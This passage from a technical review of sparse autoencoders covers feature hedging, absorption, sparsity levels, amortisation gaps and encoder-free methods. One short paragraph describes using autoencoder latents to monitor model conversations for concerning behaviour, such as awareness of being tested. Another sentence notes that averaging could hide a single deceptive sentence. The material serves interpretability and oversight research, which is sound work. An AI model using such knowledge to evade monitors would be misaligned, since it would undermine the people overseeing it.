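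Steering with many latents at once raises a different selection problem, because the highest-ranked latents are not always the best set. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank latents by how differently they behave on examples with and without the desired behaviour. In one experiment, they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. The researchers attribute this partly to feature splitting, which can give some fragments of a useful feature low ranks.

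Liu and colleagues' remedy adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked latents. It raised success rates on three tasks by up to 4.5 percentage points, but usually by less than two. The best SAE method beat both difference in means and a linear probe in five of six comparisons, which did not include prompting.

None of these three studies retrained an SAE, so much of the apparent failure at steering came from how researchers chose and labelled latents. Even with better choices, SAEs still steer models less effectively than prompting does.

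### Discovering unexpected behaviour

SAEs are more clearly useful when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about harm. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in other datasets, but showed that examining what a linear probe responds to could also reveal them.

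Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate conversations in which its models behave in concerning ways. Researchers look for latents active in those conversations, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested, and can then monitor other conversations for them. The volume of output makes this difficult, since an SAE with an L0 of 50 gives 15,000 activations for a 300-token response, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

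In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme described turn-averaged SAEs, which address this by learning to reconstruct the average of the model's activations over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. The SAE gives about 50 activations for the whole response. Averaging also favours general properties, because a feature with strength 1 on only one of 300 tokens contributes about 0.003 to the average, while one with strength 0.3 on every token contributes 0.3.

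A turn-averaged SAE was compared with an ordinary SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A language model judging descriptions of whole turns chose the turn-averaged latents 77 percent of the time. When it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often identify specific phrases. Averaging could also hide a brief but important event, such as one deceptive sentence in a long answer.

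The encoder and decoder keep the same form, so this is a change to training alone. But the finished SAE must also be used on averages, so the change does not repair ordinary SAEs. It gives researchers a different, coarser view of the model.

### Views on whether the problems are tractable

Researchers who still expect SAEs to improve disagree about where the improvement will come from. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls giving up on SAEs an overcorrection, though he admits they did not help in his own research. He argues that a good share of latents are already interpretable, and that researchers can tell whether an SAE has missed something important from the error term they keep when tracing a computation. He thinks some of the disappointing results are due to poor automated labelling.

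He thinks the remaining problems are largely engineering ones. His proposals include using reinforcement learning to train how the SAE chooses latents, and letting it consider earlier tokens when choosing them. Reinforcement learning could leave the SAE's architecture unchanged, but using earlier tokens would require a new encoder. He also acknowledges that the assumption of one direction per concept may be wrong, in which case SAEs would need a different model of how concepts are represented.

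Jørgensen and Hansen think SAEs can meet some of the original hopes, mainly as research tools, because steering with a latent causally tests its label. They do not recommend steering for products because they regard it as controlled damage to the model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that SAE failures have no single cause. An SAE may fail because it assumes the wrong kind of structure, allows too few or too many active latents, was trained on too little relevant data, or computes its latents inaccurately. They recommend changing one of these factors at a time, which published comparisons often do not do. In a test of controlling a model's output language, for example, difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers,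 so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

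## Merged features: dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse

One possible reason for these weak results is that many latents mix several features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that this happens when features are correlated and the dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own. They call this effect feature hedging and suspect it is a major reason SAEs perform worse than supervised methods. Dictionaries with enough latents can have a similar problem if too few are allowed to fire at once.

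### Why squared error favours a mixture

In the example used earlier for absorption, a parent feature with direction w1 appears alone on 20 percent of inputs and together with its child, w2, on another 10 percent. Suppose that an SAE has only one latent, which takes the value 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder direction is w1, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, so the average squared error is 0.1. If the direction is w1 + t·w2, the average error is

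0.2t² + 0.1(1 − t)²

This error is lowest at t = 1/3, where it is about 0.067. The latent then adds a third of the child's direction even when the child is absent. This creates a small error on many inputs but reduces a large error on a few, which lowers the overall error because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the encoder can also adapt, the best single latent has w1 + 0.41·w2 in both its encoder and its decoder, and the error falls to 0.059.

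The sparsity penalty does not cause this mixture. The latent fires on the same 30 percent of inputs whatever its direction, so the number of active latents stays the same. When Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a similar pair of features, adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum.

Since squaring is the cause, a different measure of error might help. With plain distance in place of squared distance, the average error in the first calculation is

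0.2t + 0.1(1 − t)

which is lowest at t = 0, the correct direction. The researchers who described hedging tried switching to this loss partway through training. It removed hedging in small synthetic examples, but it failed when correlations were stronger and made no clear difference on language models. Plain distance works in the example only because the parent appears alone more often than with its child. A feature such as "noun" never appears without some particular noun, so no input contains the parent's direction by itself.

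### Experiments with a single latent

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features and varied how often the features appeared together:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. The decoder's offset took on the other feature, at a strength equal to its frequency.
- When one feature was the child of the other and accompanied it 20 percent of the time, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. A stronger L1 penalty did not help.
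- When the features were positively correlated but could each appear alone, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. Mixing makes the latent fire when the other feature appears alone, and the penalty discourages that.
- When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the other feature. The penalty made no difference, because subtracting a feature causes no extra firing.

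SAEs with two latents learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases, so the mixing came from having too few latents. In the parent and child case, a second latent would have caused absorption instead.

### Measuring hedging in language models

In language models, whose true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove the part from the old one. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to a copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million. Let δᵢ be the difference between latent i's decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average over the old latents of

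‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the new latents' directions and P_rand onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The measure uses the decoder because absorption alters the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction alone.

In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, hedging was far stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width grew but did not reach zero in any SAE, even at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages mixing of positively correlated features.

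In one case, a single latent added to the dictionary came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files. The pair fits the parent and child pattern well. But a positive hedging degree could also have other causes. For example, if a general latent splits into narrower ones when the dictionary grows, its decoder direction may shift relative to the new latents even if it had not mixed separate features.

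### Narrow dictionaries hedge and wide ones absorb

Absorption and hedging can both arise from the same pair of features, but they respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of training that rewards it | sparsity penalty or limit | squared reconstruction error |
| Becomes worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |
| Effect on the parent latent | stays silent on some cases | direction includes part of the child |
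| Relation it needs between features | one implies the other | any correlation |

The Matryoshka loss prevents absorption, but its small groups of latents are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Suppose that the smallest group has only the parent latent, with decoder direction w1 + t·w2, and the full SAE also has a child latent. On inputs with both features, the child latent can add less of w2 to make up for the mixture. When the parent appears alone, no latent can remove the unwanted t·w2, so the full SAE has an average error of 0.2t². If the smaller group's error has weight β, the total is

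β(0.2t² + 0.1(1 − t)²) + 0.2t²

which is lowest at t = β/(3β + 2). The ordinary Matryoshka loss has β = 1 and gives t = 1/5, so the full group's error reduces hedging but does not eliminate it. Widening the full dictionary would not help the smallest group much, since the experimenter sets its size separately.

Chanin and colleagues proposed tuning these weights. In this example, lowering β to 1/4 reduces t to 1/11, but a lower weight also weakens the protection against absorption. With an L1 penalty, the ordinary Matryoshka loss leaves the parent latent λ/2 too low on child cases. Weighting by β raises this shortfall to λ/(2β), which is four times as large at β = 1/4. Hedging and absorption can partly cancel in the parent latent's encoder, because hedging adds some of the child's direction and absorption subtracts some.

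On synthetic data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. The SAE started from the correct solution and stayed close to it, so this doesn't show that training would find that solution from another starting point. When the children accompanied the parent 2, 20 and 50 percent of the time, no single weight worked well for all three. At the best compromise, the parent latent still hedged the most common child slightly, and the rarest child's latent took over some of the parent's cases. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but did not test this.

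Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five groups on Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds for each setting. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, on classifiers built from a few latents, and on a test of removing one concept without damaging others. Absorption remained low. A related test, removing a misleading cue from a classifier, gave better results with higher multiples, and they could not explain the difference. None of these scores measures hedging directly. The new weights change only the training, and the evidence suggests that they balance hedging and absorption better without removing either.

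### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE with a latent for every feature still mixes features if its L0 is too low. Suppose that two features each appear alone on 20 percent of inputs and together on 10 percent, and that the SAE has two latents but only one can fire at a time. If both latents have the correct directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.1. The error falls to 0.059 if one latent keeps its correct direction and the other, which also covers the joint inputs, takes the same mixed direction as the single latent above.

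Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a two-feature case of this kind that training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They confirmed this with five features, two of them present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, but its latents took on positive amounts of positively correlated features and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. When the features were uncorrelated, the trained latents did not mix them. In a language model, such mixing could put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry, only because the two seldom occur together.

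A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5 every latent mixed features, while at 18 many latents were still correct. Too high an L0 causes mixing for a different reason. When an SAE can activate more latents than there are features present, it can build one feature out of several latents whose unwanted parts cancel, so it can reconstruct the input accurately without each latent matching a feature. Minimising reconstruction error allows such mixtures but does not favour them.

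Whether L0 starts too high or too low can affect which features an SAE learns. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature experiment, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while a dictionary with the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary had the higher error wherever L0 was below 11, so a researcher using this plot would have rejected a training method that recovered the true features perfectly.

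Much of the evidence for newer activation functions is this kind of comparison. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs may still have better features than the original design, but lower error at a low L0 does not establish that. The slightly higher error of Matryoshka SAEs is likewise not strong evidence against them. The plots are more reliable for comparing designs once L0 is high enough, but judging whether it is requires knowing what L0 the data need.

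### Estimating a suitable L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a suitable L0 from the decoder alone, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain parts of the same features. On the synthetic data with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the combined L0 of the 25 most common features. Those latents were cleanest near that value but still hedged, so a suitable L0 does not make up for a lack of width. The lower value for the narrower SAEs also implies that wider dictionaries generally need a higher L0.

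Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell below roughly 200, overlap between latents rose sharply. Classifiers built from a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200, on the more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. The overlap measure was less informative at higher L0. In one Gemma layer it hardly changed over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. It would also be a poor guide for methods such as OrtSAE, whose loss directly reduces overlap.

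A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, the projections of inputs onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features. JumpReLU SAEs performed better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, probably because each latent has its own threshold.

A quick search of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs, showed that L0 values below 100 are common even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This is plausible, but they extrapolate from a few layers of two small models, and good classification is only indirect evidence that the features are correct. They also suspect that low L0 explains some of the disappointing steering results. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally well, which counts against this.

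Raising L0 has an advantage over changing the width, because absorption also tends to be milder in less sparse SAEs. However, it gives researchers more activations to interpret.

### How far cheaper training can help

Wide SAEs are becoming less demanding to train. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire describes training an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one H100 graphics processor, with Gemma 2 2B running on the same device. Two changes made this possible, each roughly doubling the feasible width. One stores the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits per number. The other recomputes large intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory. At the reported speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

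The million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, enough to show that training works but not whether the dictionary is good. The largest dictionary tested for quality had 524,288 latents. Across a 16-fold range of widths and an 8-fold range of training data, classifiers built from a few latents had AUROC scores between 0.775 and 0.792, compared with 0.926 for a probe on the raw activations. If narrow dictionaries were the main cause of this gap, one might expect wider ones to reduce it. However, the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.028, and more absorption could have offset any benefit from less hedging.

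Wider dictionaries also did worse on unusual inputs relative to ordinary ones. The first positions in a text have very large activations, and the experimenter had left them out of training. As the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, the error at these positions rose from 2.8 to 17.3 times the error on ordinary tokens. These SAEs used full precision, so low-precision arithmetic did not cause the increase.

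Even a million latents may be far too few. In designing *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated how much overlap a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The figure of a billion is an assumption, but if it were right, a million-latent dictionary could give only one feature in a thousand its own latent.

Hedging could still be mild in such a dictionary, because rare features contribute little. In the single-latent example, the decoder includes each missing feature in proportion to how often it accompanies the parent. If 100 perpendicular features without latents each accompany the parent 10 percent of the time, their combined contribution is as long as w1. If 10,000 such features each accompany it 0.1 percent of the time, the average number present is the same, but the combined contribution is a tenth as long. A wider dictionary that gives latents to the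 common features should therefore greatly reduce hedging without eliminating it, which is consistent with the measurements up to 65,536 latents.

### When the model itself merges features

Shi and colleagues object that whether a merged latent is an error depends on what the SAE should recover. If a language model gives correlated words such as "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues' small autoencoder did, a latent that mixes them may describe the model correctly, even though it does not match the separate properties of the text. Splitting the latent would then make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

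The objection does not apply to the synthetic experiments on hedging, in which the SAE received a sum of known, perpendicular directions. For language models, the measurements of hedging partly answer it. When Chanin and colleagues added new latents, the existing ones changed direction although the language model had not changed, so their directions before and after cannot both match the model's own exactly. This suggests that the width of the dictionary affects the mixture, but it does not show which width gives the right one. To determine the right mixture for a particular latent, researchers need separate evidence of how the model uses the features, such as an experiment that changes one feature and leaves the other alone.

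## What has been proved about the training objective and the encoder

Merged features show that an SAE's loss can be lowest at the wrong dictionary. That is one of three places where the recovery of a model's features can fail:

- The loss may have the wrong optimum, so that even perfect training gives wrong features. A different loss could repair this.
- Training may not reach the optimum. A better starting point, optimiser or schedule, or more data, could help.
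- The encoder may be unable to compute the right code for an input, even with the right dictionary. This generally needs a different encoder.

The three interact in practice because training adjusts the dictionary using the encoder's codes, so errors in the codes cause errors in the dictionary updates. Proofs exist for all three, but each proof depends on assumptions that real SAEs do not fully meet.

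### When the true features minimise the loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. It has no offsets, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. They assumed that features were independent and never negative, and that no two feature directions had a positive cosine similarity.

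The positive result concerns extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. In that case, if the SAE has at least as many latents as features, the true directions minimise the loss and the encoder returns the correct feature strengths.

The condition on directions is restrictive because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive overlaps. In GPT-2 small, the theorem therefore covers at most 1,536 features. Cui and colleagues' own synthetic experiments put 200 features into 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could satisfy the condition.

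Recovery generally fails when features occur together. For example, suppose two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, leaving 0.2, so the SAE detects only the first feature, at a strength of 0.2. The activation would be the same if the first feature were present alone at 0.2, so no choice of loss, optimiser or encoder could distinguish the two cases from that activation. The failure in this example therefore comes from the model's representation, not from SAE training.

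Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions minimise the loss at any level of sparsity if the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This is easy to confirm for opposite pairs, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly. The claim does not seem to hold for the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart. When two of those features are present together, the SAE outputs each at half strength, so slightly increasing all the weights would lower the loss.

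Their remedy changes only the loss, multiplying the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight. The weight should be smaller where more features interfere, but interference cannot be observed directly, so they use variance as a stand-in and give more weight to coordinates with high variance. On synthetic data, this brought the codes closer to the true feature strengths when features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, automated interpretability scores rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the model's 12 layers. Those scores do not measure whether the true features were recovered, and a weight based on variance could fail badly in models where a few massive activations account for nearly all the variance.

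### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow the encoder and decoder to differ. They too leave out offsets and the sparsity penalty. They replace the true loss with a simpler one that sums the error on each feature as if that feature always appeared alone.

One of their results is that an SAE can reconstruct everything perfectly without recovering any feature. Suppose that four features point right, left, up and down in a plane, and that a ReLU SAE has four latents along the diagonals. When the "right" feature is present at strength 1, the two diagonal latents on either side of it each fire at about 0.71. Their vertical parts cancel, and the output is exactly right. The same works for every point in the plane, so the reconstruction error is zero although no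 latent matches a feature. (This is also an exception to a theorem by Cui and colleagues, which says that the true directions are the only optimum when there are as many latents as features.)

The tie exists because the analysis leaves out the L1 penalty. Including it would favour the correct directions in this case, as it does with the cancelling pairs of latents described earlier.

Tang and colleagues' other main result is about training that stops too early. Their example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and outputs half of each, and the other is dead. The total error is 1, while a correct dictionary would have an error of 0. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. They call such a point a partial minimum and prove that one exists for a wide range of patterns in which latents respond to several features.

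Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, which may still lower the loss when changing either one alone cannot. The theorem therefore shows that training can stall at these points, but not how often it ends there. In the example, training can escape if the dead latent is revived, as resampling does. When Tang and colleagues resampled dead latents in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, training reached a lower loss.

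If absorption is a partial minimum with a higher loss than the correct solution, as Tang and colleagues explain it, a better optimiser should reduce it. A better optimiser would not help if absorption lowers the loss, as the explanation based on the sparsity penalty holds. The two explanations could both be true, but of different losses. Because Tang and colleagues left out the penalty, their result cannot show which explanation applies to standard SAEs.

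The simplified loss is also accurate only when features are extremely rare. If each of n features is present with probability q, the simplified loss differs from the true loss by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest error on any input. At q = 1/n, the highest frequency the theorem allows, this bound equals C and guarantees nothing useful. The synthetic benchmark in the same work has 1,000 features, each present 1 percent of the time, so an average input contains ten.

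Tang and colleagues propose guiding training towards the true features with feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. On their benchmark, a TopK SAE trained with anchoring recovered 87.6 percent of the features that were not anchored, up from 84.9 percent without the penalty. The type of SAE mattered far more, since ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of the features to the required accuracy, with or without anchoring.

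Neither theory covers the losses most relevant to absorption, such as the standard L1 loss on correlated features. Shi and colleagues, however, cite a proof that one SAE variant, Group Bias Adaptation, recovers features if activations follow a specified model. It adjusts the offsets during training so that groups of latents fire at chosen frequencies. In figures that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, it recovered all 128 synthetic features when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9 percent when they did not. So a change to training can come with a guarantee, provided researchers know roughly how often the features occur.

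### Training that reconstructs well and then stalls

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* tested ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. An average input contained about eight features, or fewer when many of the features were children that appeared only with a parent. No training run recovered the full dictionary, either among the 200 that used the whole dataset at every update or among the 3,300 that used small batches, as is usual in practice.

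The reconstruction error collapsed within a few thousand updates, and then the L1 penalty fell extremely slowly as the decoder directions turned. In the full-dataset runs, the SAEs ended with almost perfect reconstructions, but the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, where random directions in this space would reach about 0.35. The share of latents active on each input was also 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active.

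Training for 400,000 updates instead of 200,000 raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729 in the setting with the best alignment. Doubling the width in another setting raised the typical similarity more, from 0.572 to 0.712, but the SAEs still closely matched under 4 percent of the features.

These results alone cannot show in which of the three places the fault lies. The optimiser may have stalled, or the slow plateau may be close to the best this encoder can achieve under this loss. Training the best encoder for the true dictionary and comparing its loss with the plateau would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiments did not use resampling or auxiliary losses, or test TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. They do show that an SAE can have low reconstruction error while recovering almost none of the true features, even when those features are independent.

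### The amortisation gap

An ordinary encoder applies the same weights to every input. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each input is slower but can give a better code. Researchers call the encoder's approach amortised because it learns to infer codes once, during training, and they call the accuracy it loses the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse code on every input. Better training can therefore close part of the gap, but not the part caused by the encoder's limited expressiveness.

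Suppose two features have overlapping directions, d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8). An encoder row equal to d1 outputs 0.6 when only feature 2 is present. Changing the row to (1, −0.75) makes that output 0, because the new row is perpendicular to d2. With only two features, the SAE could recover both perfectly.

Now add a third feature in the same plane, d3 = (0.6, −0.8). The table shows what each row reads for feature 1:

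| Features present, each at strength 1 | Correct value | Row (1, 0) | Row (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The correction for feature 2 doubles the error for feature 3. A row that gives zero for both features would have to be perpendicular to d2 and d3, and the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector. With the row (1, 0), a threshold just above 0.6 removes both false readings, but the latent still has the value 1.6 when features 1 and 2 are present together. The latent also misses feature 1 whenever that feature is weaker than the threshold.

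Solving for the non-negative code that reconstructs the input exactly with the smallest L1 penalty gives the correct answer in all four rows. It fails if features 2 and 3 appear together, because their sum is (1.2, 0) and the code with the smallest penalty is then feature 1 alone at 1.2.

O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If features are sparse enough, the true code can be recovered in principle, according to compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The paper proves that even then, an encoder that applies one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap. Changing the loss, data or optimiser cannot remove the gap for such features. The theorem does not give the size of the gap in a language model.

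### Solving for the code on each input

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on synthetic data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per input. They trained ordinary SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and compared the encoder's codes with codes optimised separately for each input. In the table, dictionary match is the average cosine similarity between true directions and their matched latents, and the last two columns give the correlation between true and estimated feature strengths.

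| SAE and number of features | Dictionary match | Encoder's codes | Codes solved per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK, 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Solving for the codes removed most of the remaining error when the dictionary was nearly correct, but did not help when the dictionary was wrong. Replacing the encoder of a finished SAE therefore helps only if training has already found good directions.

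Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, has no encoder even during training. On each batch it takes four steps:

1. It finds a sparse code for every input by repeatedly reducing the reconstruction error, subtracting a small amount for the L1 penalty, and setting negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the active latents but recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which removes shrinkage.
3. It identifies latents that are active together and have very similar directions.
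4. It updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and to push those similar directions apart.

The synthetic tests covered 16 settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and feature frequencies from equal to very uneven. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all of them, while ordinary SAEs failed in the harder ones. This is strong evidence that a sparse sum of single directions can be learned when the data have that form. But the features were independent in every setting, so the tests did not include the correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

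The gains on real activations were smaller. Choi and colleagues trained on two vision models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and measured agreement between seeds. The average similarity of matched decoder directions was 0.84, 17.6 percent above the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Agreement between latent activations improved more, by 13.3 percent over the best alternative.

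ConSDL's latents were no better than TopK's for detecting concepts in text. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, classifiers using five latents scored an AUROC of 0.78 with ConSDL and 0.80 with TopK on Pythia.

Accurate inference was also not enough by itself. With the first step alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents died on Pythia, and agreement between seeds was 0.29. Recalculating the strengths without the penalty raised agreement to 0.84 and left no dead latents, but about 3,200 latents were near-duplicates. Penalising similar directions removed the duplicates and lowered agreement slightly, to 0.81. So much of the benefit on this model came from correcting shrinkage, a defect of the loss, after the solver had chosen the latents.

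Researchers could also use a solver during training and then fit an ordinary encoder to the finished dictionary. The final SAE would have the standard form, so this would count as a change to training alone. The encoder would still encode some inputs incorrectly. In the 3,072-feature tests, ordinary encoders with nearly correct dictionaries produced codes that had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86 with the true strengths, which gives a rough idea of how large the errors would be.

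### Explaining away and rare features

Overlapping features also cause trouble for a probabilistic reason, which statisticians call explaining away. Wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass looks the same.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, assume that features are independently on or off and that the activation contains random noise. They proved that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, an encoder that applies a fixed function to a single projection of the input cannot compute the exact probability that the feature is present. With noise, two such features are enough. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and, with a fixed threshold, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.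 It does not cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the others. An encoder could still come close to the correct probability, so the proof does not show that the error matters in practice.

BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, updates the probability of every feature over several steps, and at each step features that already explain part of the input suppress overlapping ones. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature appears, so a feature present once in 10,000 inputs is learned 100 times more slowly than one present once in 100. BeFOND trains the dictionary with a natural gradient, which measures each update by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its weights. Vafaii and colleagues prove that this cancels the dependence on frequency if the codes are held fixed and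 their statistics match those the model predicts.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy of one-latent classifiers | Changing one attribute without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE on each test, same data | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, 8 billion tokens | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference, standard optimiser | 0.751 | 0.685 |

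The last row best separates the effect of the encoder from that of training, because its method also refined its codes over several steps but did worse than the ordinary SAEs. BeFOND's advantage therefore probably depends on its learning rule as well as its inference. Vafaii and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which iterative inference on an SAE's existing dictionary also failed to close the gap in feature recovery. An SAE with an ordinary encoder could use a similar learning rule, which would be a change to training alone.

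### Is sparsity the wrong signal?

Shi and colleagues conclude that accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the true feature directions. They also stress that the negative theorems prove that failures occur within specified models, not that every trained dictionary must have them.

The theorems do not support the stronger claim that sparsity is the wrong training signal altogether. Cui et al. and Tang et al. analysed losses without a sparsity penalty, and in the example with diagonal latents, the penalty is what picks out the true features. ConSDL, which relies on an L1 penalty to choose its active latents, recovers independent features almost perfectly.

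The case against the standard penalty is much stronger when one feature implies another. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* cites a proof for one parent feature and one child feature, which assumes that every input gets its best possible code, so there is no amortisation gap. The best dictionary still has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child combined, which is the full absorption described earlier. A perfect encoder would therefore not remove the incentive for absorption, and removing it would require a different loss.

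## Tests on synthetic data with known features

The proofs show what can go wrong under simplified assumptions, and experiments on synthetic data can measure how much goes wrong in less simple conditions. The experimenter chooses a set of feature directions, decides which features are present on each input, and adds their directions together to make artificial activations. The SAE is trained only on these activations, but the experimenter can compare its latents directly with the true features. When an SAE is trained on a language model's activations instead, a low score on a practical task could mean that the SAE missed a feature, that the model has no such feature, or that the task was a poor test.

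### Two scores for recovery

The F1 score measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. It pairs each latent with the true feature whose direction is most similar, and combines precision and recall. If a feature is present on 100 inputs, and its latent fires on 90 of them and on 30 others, the latent's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1 score is 0.82. The SAE's score is the average over its latents.

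The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the directions of latents match those of the true features. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with true features one-to-one. Despite its name, the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of these pairs.

The scores can disagree, as the earlier example of full absorption shows. The parent latent points exactly along the parent's direction, so its similarity is 1, but it fires on only two thirds of the parent's cases, which lowers its F1 score to 0.8. The child latent has an F1 score of 1 because it fires exactly when the child is present, but its similarity is only 0.71 because its direction is halfway between the parent's and the child's.

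### SynthSAEBench

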